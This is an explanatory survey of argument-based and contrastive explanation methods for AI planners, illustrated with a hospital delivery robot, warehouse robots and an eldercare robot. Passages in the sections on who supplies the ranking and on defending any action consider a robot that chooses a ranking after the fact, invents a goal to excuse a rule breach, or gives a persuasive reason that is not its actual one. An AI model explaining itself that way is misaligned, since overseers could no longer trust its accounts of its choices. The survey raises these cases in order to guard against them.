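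One example is a government that wants fewer road deaths and can either install speed cameras or educate drivers. Cameras intrude on privacy, while education strains the budget. If drivers slow down for cameras and slower traffic kills fewer people, the choice depends on whether privacy or the budget ranks higher.

| Ranking | Policy |
|---|---|
| Budget, then life, then privacy | Install cameras |
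| Budget, then privacy, then life | Do neither |
| Life above both budget and privacy | Either is acceptable; education spares privacy |

In the last row, the two arguments promote the same value, so the ranking alone is not enough to choose between them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would choose education, because then the government has no privacy objection to override.

### Plans that miss goals and break rules

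Shams, De Vos and colleagues, in *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, apply preferences to whole plans. Their agent has goals and is subject to norms. When the agent takes a certain action, a norm obliges it to take another action, or prohibits it from doing so, before a deadline.

In one example, an employee wants to go on strike, submit a report and obtain a certificate. No plan achieves both of the first two goals, because she must stay out of the office to strike but be there to submit the report. Company funding obliges her to attend a meeting, and taking a theory test obliges her to attend an interview. Maternity leave forbids her from going to the office or attending meetings. She prefers submitting the report to obeying the office ban, and the interview to the meeting.

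For each plan, the system builds a framework containing an argument for the plan, one for every goal that at least one plan can achieve, and one for every norm that this plan triggers. The argument for a goal attacks the plan if the plan does not achieve that goal, and the argument for a norm attacks it if the plan breaks that norm. These attacks succeed regardless of the agent's preferences. Arguments for conflicting goals and norms also attack one another, but such an attack fails if the agent prefers the attacked goal or norm to the attacking one.

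A plan is *justified* if it belongs to at least one preferred extension. This means that every goal it misses and every norm it breaks must be excused by a goal it achieves or a norm it obeys.

| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms broken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report | None | Not justified |
| 2 | Report, certificate | Meeting | Justified, joint best |
| 3 | Report, certificate | Meeting, office ban | Justified |
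| 4 | Strike, certificate | Meeting | Justified, joint best |

Plan 1 breaks no norm, but it is not justified because it omits the certificate even though nothing else in the plan conflicts with getting one. To choose among the justified plans, the system compares the goals they achieve and then, if these are tied, the norms they break. It uses the agent's preferences if they are complete enough to rank the plans, and otherwise it counts the goals or norms. Here each justified plan achieves two goals, so the system compares the norms they break and rules out plan 3, which breaks two.

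The system explains the result through a dialogue game in which one player defends the plan and the other questions it. For plan 4, the questioner asks why the employee does not submit the report, and the defender answers that she goes on strike, which conflicts with submitting it. The questioner then asks why she misses the meeting, and the defender answers that she attends the interview, which conflicts with the meeting. If a plan is justified, the defender can always win. Oren's earlier *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* uses argument schemes to derive preferences over courses of action from goals and obligations. According to Shams and colleagues, that approach can explain why one course is preferable to another but not why a course misses a goal or breaks a norm.

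However, a listener can't tell from the answers in the dialogue which choice followed from the employee's preferences and which they left open. She has no preference between the strike and the report, so a defender of plan 2 could give the same answer in reverse. She does prefer the interview to the meeting, but the defender in the dialogue never mentions this. Shams and colleagues had not yet tested the explanations on people, though they intended to measure how likely people were to accept the system's recommendation.

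### The quiet zone

Suppose the hospital's ramp crosses a quiet zone closed to robots, and a service corridor avoids the zone. The ramp takes 14 minutes and the corridor 15, so both routes meet the deadline of minute 16. The prohibition takes effect when the robot loads the medicine, so it applies whichever route the robot takes.

If the only goal is delivery by minute 16, the robot needs no ranking. The corridor achieves the goal without breaking the rule, so the ramp plan has no excuse and only the corridor plan is justified. But the hospital may also want medicine to arrive as early as possible. Let the second goal be arrival by minute 14, which only the ramp can achieve. This goal now conflicts with the rule:

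Rule → Ramp plan
Speed → Corridor plan
Rule ↔ Speed

| Ranking | Accepted | Justified plan | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above rule | Speed | Ramp | Ramp |
| Rule above speed | Rule | Corridor | Corridor |
| No ranking | Speed in one extension, Rule in the other | Both | Ramp |

The last row is worrying because the robot drives through the quiet zone to save a minute. Without a ranking, both plans are justified, and the system of Shams and colleagues compares goals before norms. It therefore chooses the ramp, which achieves both goals, over the corridor, which achieves only one. A hospital that regards the rule as binding has to rank it above speed explicitly.

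The travel times, the deadline and the rule are the same in every row, so they can't explain why the robot's route changes. "The robot took the corridor because the ramp crosses a quiet zone" is incomplete, since the ramp crosses that zone even when the robot takes it. A better explanation would be "The ramp is a minute faster, but it crosses a quiet zone, and the hospital ranks the quiet-zone rule above early arrival." From this, the nurse knows which route to expect tomorrow. If she disagrees with the choice, she can also see that her dispute is with the hospital's ranking rather than the robot's arithmetic.

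### An agent that weighs duties by degree

Ranking speed against the quiet-zone rule ignores how much time the robot would save. If speed comes first, the robot will enter the quiet zone to save one minute as readily as to save ten. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an eldercare robot whose preferences do depend on amounts. The robot scores each possible action on seven duties, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative numbers for violating it.

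The preferences come from ethicists, who judged which of two actions was better in a series of cases. A learning program turned their judgements into a principle with ten clauses. Each clause sets a minimum for the difference between two actions on every duty, and one action is preferable to another if the differences reach all the minimums in at least one clause. The program raised the minimums until the principle agreed with the ethicists on every case.

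In one situation, a patient has refused her medication after a reminder. The robot could warn her that it will notify an overseer, or it could charge its battery. The seventh clause favours the warning.

| Duty | Warn | Charge | Difference | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
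| Maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Liao and colleagues translate the scores and clauses into ABA. The argument for each action assumes that its consequences are acceptable, and a preferable action attacks that assumption. The robot can then explain that it chose to warn the patient because no other action is preferable. It rejected charging because preventing harm with a warning outweighs both the loss of autonomy and the benefit of a fuller battery. Immediately notifying the overseer scores the same as warning the patient, except that it violates the patient's autonomy more, so the robot rejects that too.

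The robot actually decides by sorting its actions with the principle. Liao and colleagues prove that the actions the arguments support are exactly those that can come first in the sort. The arguments also use the same scores and clauses as the sort, so they are closer to how the robot decides than a justification built independently afterwards.

The robot cannot fully answer some questions about its choice. If the patient's daughter asks why it didn't remind her mother again, it has no argument to show her, because the system normally builds arguments only for actions that satisfy at least one duty, and a second reminder satisfies none in this situation. If she asks why preventing harm outweighs autonomy, the robot can cite the seventh clause but not the cases from which the program learned it. Liao and colleagues leave linking the clause to those cases for future work.

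### Who supplies the ranking

The eldercare robot's ranking comes from ethicists, while the employee's preferences are an input to the system. In many agent systems, the designer fixes the preferences in advance. Atkinson and colleagues doubt this is enough, citing the philosopher John Searle's view that people usually work out their preferences while deciding what to do. They suggest that who has authority can depend on the question. In government, for instance, advisers establish the facts and ministers choose between values. A hospital could likewise let the robot's engineers supply the travel times and the ward's managers decide whether speed or quiet matters more.

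A listener may have her own ranking, which complicates explanation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that a persuader has to find arguments that succeed under the listener's ranking, which may not be the arguments that convinced the persuader. A robot that took the corridor to obey the rule might tell a nurse who cares little for the rule that the corridor is easier on its battery. That argument could be sound and could satisfy her, but it would not be faithful to the robot's actual reason.

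Even with an agreed procedure, extensions may conflict. The grounded rule can then leave a robot without a plan, whereas Shams and colleagues accept any plan that appears in at least one preferred extension. In a value-based framework, each audience has a single preferred extension, provided that no arguments with the same value attack one another in a cycle. Two audiences can still reach different answers. The eldercare robot can also face a tie if one clause favours the first action and another favours the second. Its principle then gives no ethical reason to choose either, and the robot can truthfully tell the patient only that both were acceptable and it picked one.

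### Can a system defend whatever it did?

If the robot may choose its ranking after the trip, it can defend taking either the ramp or the corridor. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument *subjectively acceptable* if at least one audience accepts it, *objectively acceptable* if every audience does, and *indefensible* if none does. Finding out whether any ranking makes an argument acceptable is NP-complete, but this does little to stop the robot from finding a convenient ranking when there are few values. Three values have only six strict orderings, and a program can try them all.

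Some plans cannot be defended under any ranking of the listed goals and norms. Suppose the robot takes the ramp, stops for two minutes in the quiet zone and arrives at minute 16, so that it both breaks the rule and misses the early arrival. To excuse both failures, the system would have to reject both Rule and Speed. But each can be defeated only by the other, so one of them always survives and defeats the plan. Factual errors are just as hard to excuse, because every audience ranks truth first.

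These limits depend on a fixed list of goals. If the robot could add a new goal afterwards, such as testing its brakes in the quiet zone, and rank it first, the stop would become justified. One of the critical questions is whether a value is legitimate, but it helps only if someone raises it. The hospital can make such excuses harder to invent by recording the permitted goals and their ranking before the robot sets out.

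A recorded ranking may still support one action for several reasons. If drivers keep speeding past the cameras, the ranking that puts the budget first still supports installing them, because they help the budget. A critic might suspect that the government expected this and used saving lives as a pretext. Atkinson and Bench-Capon leave this objection out of their framework because it challenges the justification, not the action. Leaving it out makes sense for choosing a policy, but a person who wants to know the government's real reason would need an answer to it.

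## Letting a person question a finished plan

A hospital that buys its planner from a supplier usually can't rebuild it around arguments and rankings, but it can still add arguments once a plan is finished. Mahesar and Parsons's method needs only the finished plan and the planning model, so it works with any classical planner. Because the method uses no information about the planner's search, its arguments can justify the plan but can't explain how the planner found it.

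### An argument for each part of the plan

Mahesar and Parsons use the blocks world, a standard toy problem in planning. Three blocks stand in a tower, with A on B, B on C, and C on the table. The goal is to have C on A, A and B on the table, and nothing on top of B or C. A block with nothing on top of it is "clear". *Unstacking* moves a clear block from another block to the table, and *stacking* moves a clear block from the table onto another clear block. The plan has three steps, which lead through these states:

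| State | Step that leads to it | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (initial state) | C on table, B on C, A on B; A clear |
| 2 | Unstack A from B | A and C on table, B on C; A and B clear |
| 3 | Unstack B from C | A, B and C on table; all clear |
| 4 | Stack C on A | A and B on table, C on A; B and C clear |

Four argument schemes cover the parts of the plan. Unlike the schemes for choosing between values, they concern only whether the plan works.

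| Scheme | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The action's preconditions hold in the current state | It is possible to execute the action |
| State | Executing an action in the previous state deletes and adds the facts that produce this one | This state comes about |
| Goal | The action leads to a certain state, and the goal holds there | The action achieves the goal |
| Plan | Each action leads to the next state, all the goals hold in the last one, and the sequence achieves them | The plan solves the problem |

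*Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020) used an earlier action scheme, in which the planner *should* execute an action because the action achieves a goal. That scheme does not fit a step that only prepares for another one. When the lift is running, for example, the hospital robot's drive to the lift achieves no goal by itself. The newer scheme covers the drive, but shows only that it is possible. A nurse who asks why the robot is driving to the lift would learn that it was at the pharmacy and could therefore set off. To find the purpose of the drive, she would have to notice that the next action needs the robot to be at the lift.

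The goal scheme can also give odd answers, because it requires the goal to be true after the action but not false before it. For example, block B is already on the table in state 3 and stacking C on A leaves it there, so under this scheme the last step counts as achieving the goal of having B on the table. A builder could prevent this by requiring the action to add the goal to the state.

### How a question shifts the burden of proof

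The user challenges these arguments with four critical questions. Each question attacks a premise of one or more arguments, and exactly one kind of argument answers it.

| Critical question | Arguments it attacks | Argument that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it possible for this plan to be a solution? | None, since it opens the dialogue | Plan |
| Is it possible to execute this action? | Plan, state, goal | Action |
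| Is it possible to have this state? | Plan, action, goal | State |
| Is it possible to achieve this goal? | Plan | Goal |

The user does not have to give a reason for her doubt. As soon as she asks whether it is possible to unstack A from B, the argument for the plan stops being justified, and the planner has to produce a further argument to restore it. In Dung's notation:

Action argument → Question → Plan argument

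Nothing attacks the action argument unless the user asks another question, so the grounded extension contains the action argument and the plan argument. If she questions the state the action argument relies on, the planner has to defend that too.

### Who may speak, and when

The user opens the dialogue by asking whether the plan is a solution, and the two sides then make one move at a time. After an answer, the user may question that answer or go back to any earlier one. What she may ask depends on the kind of argument she questions. She can question an action argument only about a state, and a state argument only about an action. She can question a goal argument about either, and the plan argument about actions, states or goals. A shared record, the *commitment store*, holds every move. She may not ask the same question about the same part of the plan twice.

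The planner has no comparable freedom. It looks up which scheme answers the question and fills that scheme in from the planning model.

In Mahesar and Parsons's example, the user asks two questions and stops. The table continues the dialogue under the same rules, with questions a more persistent user might ask.

| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it possible for the plan to be a solution? | The three steps lead from state 1 to state 4, where all five goals hold |
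| 2 | Is it possible to unstack A from B? | Yes: in state 1, A is clear and on B |
| 3 | Is it possible to stack C on A? | Yes: in state 3, C is on the table, and C and A are clear |
| 4 | Is it possible to have state 3? | Yes: unstacking B from C in state 2 puts B on the table and leaves C clear |
| 5 | Is it possible to unstack B from C? | Yes: in state 2, B is clear and on C |
| 6 | Is it possible to have state 2? | Yes: unstacking A from B in state 1 puts A on the table and leaves B clear |

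For question 3, the user goes back to the plan argument and works backward until she reaches the first step, which she has already questioned. She can't question state 1, because the method assumes that users know the initial state is true. Six questions remain, one about state 4 and one about each of the five goals.

The dialogue can end in three ways. If the planner can't construct an argument it needs, the plan counts as invalid and the explanation as unacceptable. If the user has asked all twelve questions and received an answer to each, the plan counts as valid and the explanation as acceptable. If she stops earlier, the outcome is only that the explanation is acceptable. Stopping early therefore counts as agreement, even when the user is a nurse who leaves halfway through to attend to a patient.

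The first ending is also less informative than it could be. Suppose the plan leaves out the second step and tries to stack C on A while B is still on C. The planner can't construct the plan argument because one of its premises is false, so under the rules the dialogue ends at the first question, before the user can ask about the step that fails. Fan's method would show the user the unanswered attack on that step. A builder could get the same benefit by having the planner report which premise it could not establish.

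### What the formal properties guarantee

The central result is that the argument for the plan belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the plan is valid. If the plan is valid, the planner can answer every permitted question, and no objection survives. The dialogue always ends, since a plan has finitely many parts and the user can't repeat a question. Mahesar and Parsons also call the dialogue "sound", meaning that both sides make only permitted moves. This does not ensure that the premises are true of the world.

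To accept a valid plan, the user must be rational, meaning that she accepts every argument in the grounded extension and holds true only the facts in the planning model. The second condition excludes many people who have good reason to object. If the model lists the lift as closed but the nurse has just ridden in it, she cannot use any of the four questions to say so.

Mahesar and Parsons did not test the dialogue on users. They left several extensions for future work, including contrastive questions, strategies for finding the relevant facts in few moves, and programs that extract the arguments from a planning model. *Argument Schemes and a Dialogue System for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar, Hanheide and Parsons, 2023) is a later journal version of the approach.

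### The Scrutable Autonomous Systems prototype

A project at the University of Aberdeen, Scrutable Autonomous Systems, had already built a prototype that lets users correct the system's facts. Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues demonstrate it with a drone in *Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation*. The prototype starts from a plan that somebody has already drawn up as a chart, with forks where the drone could do different things. At each fork, it builds arguments from a set of domain rules and uses them to decide what to do, whereas Mahesar and Parsons's arguments come after the decision. The prototype's arguments do not explain why the chart contains those options and no others.

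In the demonstration, the drone has taken its photographs and should fly back to base, but it announces that it will fly to airfield B. The operator asks why it rejected the base, and the system answers that a malfunction requires an immediate landing. It also rules out airfield A because visibility there is too low for a visual landing. When the operator asks about an automated landing at airfield A, the system replies that it has detected no instrument landing system there.

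Tintarev and Kutlak (2014), in *SAsSy*, show the same prototype advising a delivery driver on the way from Edinburgh to Inverness. By default it would send him straight to Perth, but it recommends going through Stirling because the traffic is very slow. The driver asks why the traffic is slow and learns of an accident on the bridge. He knows the accident is no longer causing problems, so he retracts the fact about the accident, and the system goes back to recommending Perth. If he had ignored the advice and driven to Perth anyway, the outdated fact would have stayed in the system, and he might have had to overrule the system again on the next trip.

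The prototype uses two kinds of rule. A *strict* rule, such as "if a road is flooded, it is closed", has no exceptions. A *defeasible* rule holds by default but can have exceptions. For example, snow usually closes a road, but not if a plough has cleared it. A language component turns the rules into simple English, but leaves out the exceptions to defeasible rules to keep the text short. The driver therefore reads that snow usually closes the road but not that ploughing would reopen it, which he needs to know if he has just seen a snowplough go by.

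To settle whether a claim holds, the prototype plays a dialogue game in which one player defends the claim and the other challenges it. A later version, the grounded discussion game, has four moves. The defender states that an argument *has to* be the case. The challenger replies that an attacking argument *can* be the case, *concedes* an argument, or *retracts* an earlier challenge. For the hospital's original three arguments, it would run as follows:

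1. The defender claims that Ramp has to be the case.
2. The challenger replies that Lift, which attacks Ramp, can be the case.
3. The defender answers that Closure, which attacks Lift, has to be the case.
4. The challenger has nothing to say against Closure, so she concedes it, retracts Lift and concedes Ramp.

With the right strategy, the defender wins this game exactly when the grounded extension contains the disputed argument. The prototype's game does not guarantee this.

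The project's researchers acknowledge further limitations. Users have to phrase their questions in the system's own symbols, such as "Perth1" for Perth on the outward journey. The dialogue can't explain the preferences between rules that the system uses to settle conflicts. The arguments also can't represent time, such as the lift being closed only from minute 5 to minute 15. The researchers had not yet fully evaluated the explanations with users.

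### Removing a step from a robot's plan

Sometimes people want to know what would happen if one step of a plan did not happen. Collins, in *Argumentation for Evaluative Explanations of PDDL Plans*, works this out for steps that fail and steps that a user removes. (PDDL is a common language for describing planning problems.) In the example, two warehouse robots deliver four packages in a plan of fourteen actions. Robot 1 fails to pick up package 4, and a human overseer must decide whether to stop working and go to fix it.

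A program reads the plan and writes a rule for each action that depends on earlier ones. For example, dropping package 4 at its destination depends on picking it up and driving there. Collins sets the argument for the failed action to false, and every argument that relies on it becomes false too. This affects only the delivery of package 4, since Robot 2 carries the other three.

A separate argument scheme then determines whether the system advises the overseer to intervene. In the basic version, she should intervene if the system has received a fault signal, she has confirmed the fault, it affects a goal, and the system generally recommends intervention for faults of that type. All four conditions hold here, so she should go. In a stricter version, the fault must affect both goals 1 and 2, or both goals 3 and 4. It affects only goal 4, so she should stay. The plan and the fault are the same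 in both versions, so the difference in advice comes from a threshold that somebody at the warehouse chose, much as the hospital robot's route depended on the ranking of speed and quiet.

The system can shorten its explanation by leaving out the conditions that were met. The overseer then reads that the robot does not affect goals 1, 2 or 3 and that she should not intervene. All of this is true, but she does not learn that package 4 will stay on the shelf if she follows the advice, or that the system would normally recommend intervening for this kind of fault.

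Tracing dependencies can also overstate the damage. Robot 2 starts by driving from location 1 to location 3 to fetch package 3, then returns to location 1 to load packages 1 and 2. If the user removes the first drive, Collins's rules mark all three deliveries as lost, because the later steps depend on that trip. But the robot would still be at location 1, with room for packages 1 and 2. It could skip the steps that no longer work and deliver both, losing only package 3. This difference changes the advice under the stricter scheme, which, if its other conditions are met, calls for intervention when goals 1 and 2 are lost but not when only goal 3 is. To avoid the mistake, the system would have to simulate the rest of the plan and check whether each precondition holds for some other reason.

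Collins tested the program on problems from a planning competition and found no significant difference in performance between the smallest and largest problems. The tests measured computing performance, not whether the advice helps an overseer, and Collins left user studies for later.

### Choices for the builder

Anyone adding a dialogue to a planner must decide how much to show at first. Mahesar and Parsons begin with a summary, but their plan argument includes every state along the way. A 300-step plan has 301 states, so the first answer would also be the longest. The Aberdeen prototype explains one fact at a time and lets the user decide when to stop. This keeps each answer short even if the system has many rules, but users learn only what they think to ask about. The prototype's display offers a compromise by showing the plan with the relevant actions highlighted. In tests with small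 and medium-sized plans, people made fewer errors and responded faster with this highlighting. Hiding the other actions did not improve their performance.

Designers also have to choose whether users pick from a fixed set of questions or ask their own in English. With a fixed set, designers can prove that the planner can answer everything a user is allowed to ask, but the set excludes questions the nurse actually has, such as what a step is for. She could ask these in English, but the system would have to translate her words into its own symbols. If it mistranslates them, it may give a correct answer to a question she didn't ask.

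The most consequential choice is whether an objection can change the plan. Three decades ago, Ferguson and Allen's *Arguing About Plans* represented plans as arguments so that several participants could criticise and revise them together. In Mahesar and Parsons's dialogue, by contrast, the user can find out whether a plan is valid but can't change it. Collins designed the warehouse system for cases where replanning may be impossible, for example because a new plan would need a long safety approval or because the planning model can't represent the fault. The Aberdeen prototype changes its recommendation when a user corrects a fact, but it can only switch to another branch of the prepared chart. Caminada and colleagues were working on extending it to create and repair plans.

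Letting users correct facts also lets them introduce errors. In another example from Tintarev and Kutlak, the system rules out a route because it has the bridge's limit as 10 tons and the van's weight as 15. The driver changes the weight to 5. This repairs the system's knowledge if he is right, but if the van does weigh 15 tons, the system may send it over the 10-ton bridge and justify the route with a valid argument from a false premise.

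A more cautious system could keep both weights until somebody has checked. Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, describe dialogues for sets of contradictory facts, though not for plans. In their example, the facts about a man named Victor imply that he is both a researcher and a teaching assistant, which the rules do not allow. Either side can defend its claim, so the system concludes only that he is *possibly* a researcher. A system that treated the van the same way would conclude that it is "possibly too heavy", and the driver would know to weigh it before he reached the bridge.

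## Answering "why this plan and not another?"

Mahesar and Parsons's dialogue lets a nurse ask whether each step of the robot's plan is possible. But she may already believe the robot can get up the ramp, and want to know why it didn't take the lift. This is a contrastive question, which asks "why this and not that?". To answer it, the system has to work out what would have happened if the robot had taken the lift.

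### What people ask about plans

For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues asked 15 people with no background in planning to watch animations of three plans and write down their questions. In the animations, a family crossed a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions, and Krarup and colleagues counted 151 as contrastive questions about a decision in the plan.

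That count depends partly on how the researchers read the questions. The most common kind, with 75 examples, asked why the plan included a certain action, and the researchers treated these questions as contrastive by supplying the alternative "rather than leaving it out". Only 35 questions compared one action with another. For two of the three animations, the researchers also told participants to ask only about the plan's decisions, but 65 of the 67 questions about the third were "why" questions too.

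Supplying an alternative is reasonable, because a "why" question is hard to answer without one. Krarup and colleagues retell a story in which the bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, replied, "That's where the money is." He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other things, but not why he robbed at all. An alternative also shortens the answer. If the nurse has the lift in mind, the system can leave out what the two routes share, such as the robot's starting point.

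People ask other questions when they don't yet know how a system works. Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling. Its users at first asked mainly about the planning model, and asked about particular actions once they trusted it. They also cite a study of the computer game StarCraft in which over 70% of the questions were "what" questions, mostly about things the players could not see. Contrastive answers therefore suit people like the nurse, who already know roughly what the robot can do.

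### Planning again under a constraint

Krarup and colleagues answer a contrastive question by making the planner produce the alternative.

1. Turn the question into a constraint. If the nurse asks why the robot didn't take the lift, the constraint is that the plan must include the ride in the lift.
2. Add the constraint to the planning problem.
3. Run the same planner on the new problem.
4. Check that the new plan is also valid for the original problem.
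5. Show the two plans side by side, with the differences highlighted.
6. Let the person ask another question about either plan, and repeat.

The second step uses only the ordinary parts of a planning problem, so the planner needs no changes. To force the robot to use the lift, the system adds a new fact, "lift ridden", to both the effects of the ride and the goal. To confine an action to a certain period, the system gives it a precondition that is true only during that period.

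The 151 contrastive questions fall into seven types, each with its own constraint.

| Question | Constraint on the new plan | Times asked |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | Leave it out | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, and not that one? | Keep the plan up to this point, then do the other action | 35 |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | Include it | 17 |
| Why does this action come before that one? | Reverse their order | 10 |
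| Why does this action happen outside a certain period? | Allow it only within the period | 6 |
| Why does this action happen now, and not earlier or later? | Move it by at least a stated amount | 6 |
| Why does this action not happen during a certain period? | Do it at least once within the period | 2 |

In the main example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to store two pallets. The plan takes about 20 minutes. Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, although Tom goes past the second pallet early on. If a user asks why Tom doesn't load it, the planner produces a plan in which he does. That plan takes about 23.5 minutes. The user might also ask why Tom prepares the last shelf at minute 8, when Jerry doesn't need it until the end. If Tom waits at least eight minutes longer, the whole job takes 7.5 minutes more because he is in Jerry's way.

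*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), a forerunner of this method, defines the comparison as a list of the actions kept, removed and added, together with the difference in cost. For the delayed shelf, such a list would show that the job takes longer, but the user would have to study the new plan to find out that Tom is blocking Jerry. When Krarup and colleagues tried their system on volunteers, some asked for the logic behind an action or an explanation in sentence form. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) considers having a robot narrate both plans, so that people can follow how it infers which is better. It also notes that designers must revise fixed templates whenever they add a new quality by which to compare plans.

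The method makes several assumptions:

- The person and the planner use the same names for actions, facts and objects.
- They largely agree on what the actions do, where things start and what the goal is. Their differences mostly concern preferences and what makes a plan good.
- The planning language can express the alternative as a constraint. It has no constraint for "Why did this delivery take so long?", for example, though a user can approximate one with a series of narrower questions.
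- The planner can find a reasonably good plan under the constraint.

The planner does not need to know what the person believes, but without knowing this, the system can't tell whether a user who stops asking has accepted the plan or given up on it.

### Sending the robot to the lift

Suppose the nurse asks why the robot took the ramp and not the lift. The system requires a ride in the lift and runs the planner again. If the deadline of minute 16 is part of the goal, the planner finds nothing, because no plan that uses the lift meets it. To tell the nurse what would have happened, the system has to drop the deadline and ask for the earliest possible arrival:

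```
 0.000: (drive_to_lift robot pharmacy lift) [6.000]
15.000: (ride_to_ward robot lift ward) [2.000]
```

The ride ends at minute 17, so the system can now answer, "The robot would have arrived by lift at minute 17, one minute late."

This is true, but it could mislead the nurse. "One minute late" suggests that saving a minute anywhere would have been enough. If the robot had left the pharmacy a minute earlier, however, it would have reached the lift at minute 5, just as the lift closed, and would still have arrived at minute 17. What matters is when the lift reopens. If it reopens at minute *R*, then

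arrival by the lift = max(6, *R*) + 2

and the robot meets the deadline only if *R* is at most 14. A better answer is therefore: "By the lift, the robot would have arrived at minute 17, one minute late, because the lift was closed until minute 15. Had it reopened at minute 14, the robot would have been just on time." From the second sentence, the nurse learns which fact ruled out the lift and how much it would have had to change. She can use this the next time she sees a closure notice.

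| Lift reopens at minute | Arrival by the lift | Against the deadline (minute 16) | Against the ramp (minute 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 17 | 1 minute late | 3 minutes later |
| 14 | 16 | Just on time | 2 minutes later |
| 12 | 14 | 2 minutes early | Same time |
| 10 | 12 | 4 minutes early | 2 minutes earlier |

The lift becomes a possible route if it reopens at minute 14, but a planner that picks the earliest arrival would still choose the ramp. If the nurse knows that the lift would have been too late and wants to know when it would have been worth taking, she needs the figure of 12.

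The constraints of Krarup and colleagues can't produce either figure, because a constraint only rules out plans, whereas an earlier reopening makes new ones possible. The system has to search for the smallest change to a fact in the planning problem that would be enough. Göbelbecker and colleagues (2010), in *Coming up with good excuses*, developed this idea for problems that have no plan and called such changes "excuses". Usually several changes would work. The robot would also have been on time if the ride had taken one minute or the deadline had been minute 17. The reopening time is the most useful one to mention because it is the most likely to be different tomorrow.

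### Goals that cannot all be met

The lift and the deadline are an example of two demands that a plan can meet separately but not together. With many demands, people need to know which ones clash and what they could give up. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, answer such questions with two kinds of set:

- A *minimal unsolvable subset*, or conflict, is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan achieves all the others if any one of them is left out.
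- A *minimal correction set*, or correction, is a set of goals whose removal makes all the remaining goals achievable together, although removing only some of them would not.

In their example, a family wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the only conflict is {cooking, match}. Shopping isn't part of it because the other two clash with or without shopping. Dropping either cooking or the match resolves the conflict, so there are two corrections, {cooking} and {match}. If shopping is worth 1, cooking 2 and the match 3, the family should drop cooking, because shopping and the match are worth 4 together, while shopping and cooking are worth only 3.

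Each kind of set can be computed from the other. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. The corrections are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, because the remaining goals are achievable only if at least one goal has been dropped from every conflict. The conflicts are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the corrections. If a conflict shared no goal with some correction, all of its goals would remain after the family made that correction, so the remaining goals would still not be achievable.

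A second conflict makes this easier to see. Suppose the shop is also open only in the evening. The family has time to shop and cook, but can do neither if they go to the match. The conflicts are now {cooking, match} and {shopping, match}. The family can resolve both by dropping either the match or both cooking and shopping, so the corrections are {match} and {cooking, shopping}. With the values above, each correction gives up a total value of 3.

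### Matching questions to sets

Fouilhé and colleagues collected six types of question by interviewing the future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. Two apply when the goals a person insists on cannot all be met, and the other four apply when a plan exists but leaves out something the person wants. The table uses the original family example, with one conflict.

| Situation | Question | What the system looks up | Answer |
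|---|---|---|---|
| All three goals required | Why is this impossible? | Conflicts | Cooking clashes with the match |
| All three goals required | How can we make it possible? | Corrections | Drop cooking or drop the match |
| Plan has shopping and the match | Why are we not cooking? | Conflicts between cooking and what the plan achieves | It clashes with the match |
| Plan has shopping and the match | What if we insist on cooking? | The same conflicts | You would have to give up the match |
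| Plan has shopping and the match | Can we cook as well? | The same conflicts | No |
| Plan has shopping and the match | How can we cook? | Corrections that keep cooking | Drop the match |

"Why not", "what if" and "can" questions use the same calculation and differ only in wording. Let *A* be the goals the person asks about and *T* the goals the plan achieves. The system takes every conflict *K* within *T* ∪ *A*, removes the goals in *A*, and keeps each resulting set that contains none of the others. For cooking, *K* is {cooking, match}, and removing cooking leaves {match}.

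If there is no such conflict, the family can add the goal without giving anything up. For example, if the plan includes only the match and somebody asks why they aren't going shopping, the answer is that nothing prevents it. If removing *A* leaves an empty set, the requested goals conflict with each other. This would happen if somebody asked for both cooking and the match, and dropping shopping would not help.

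To answer "how", the system uses the corrections instead. It takes each correction that contains none of the requested goals and removes any goals that the plan doesn't achieve anyway. The remaining goals are the ones the family would have to give up.

Fouilhé and colleagues use a language model to translate people's questions into these types and to turn the resulting sets back into English. In a study of 131 people, about half used this version and the rest used a menu of fixed questions with template answers.

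As with the employee's strike and report, the clash alone doesn't explain why the plan includes the match and not cooking. That choice depends on the family's values, and the system in the study had no information about them. It could list what the family would have to give up, but it couldn't recommend a choice.

### Vague questions and poor searches

A planner can answer the wrong question if the person doesn't name an alternative. Suppose the nurse asks only "Why did the robot take the ramp?", and the system reads this as a request for a plan without the ramp. If the hospital also has a service corridor, the planner may choose that route instead. The system would then answer that the robot would have arrived by the corridor at minute 15, which is true but doesn't help a nurse who was thinking of the lift. The system could avoid this by asking which route she had in mind.

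Naming an action may not be enough either. In the warehouse, a user might ask why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4. The planner then adds that task, but no robot uses the shelf, and the job takes three minutes longer. The user can't tell whether preparing the shelf is pointless or the planner failed to find a use for it. Krarup and colleagues describe a stricter constraint that traces the suggested action's effects through later actions and requires those effects to contribute to a goal. That constraint would not suit a user who only wants to know whether Tom has time for an extra task.

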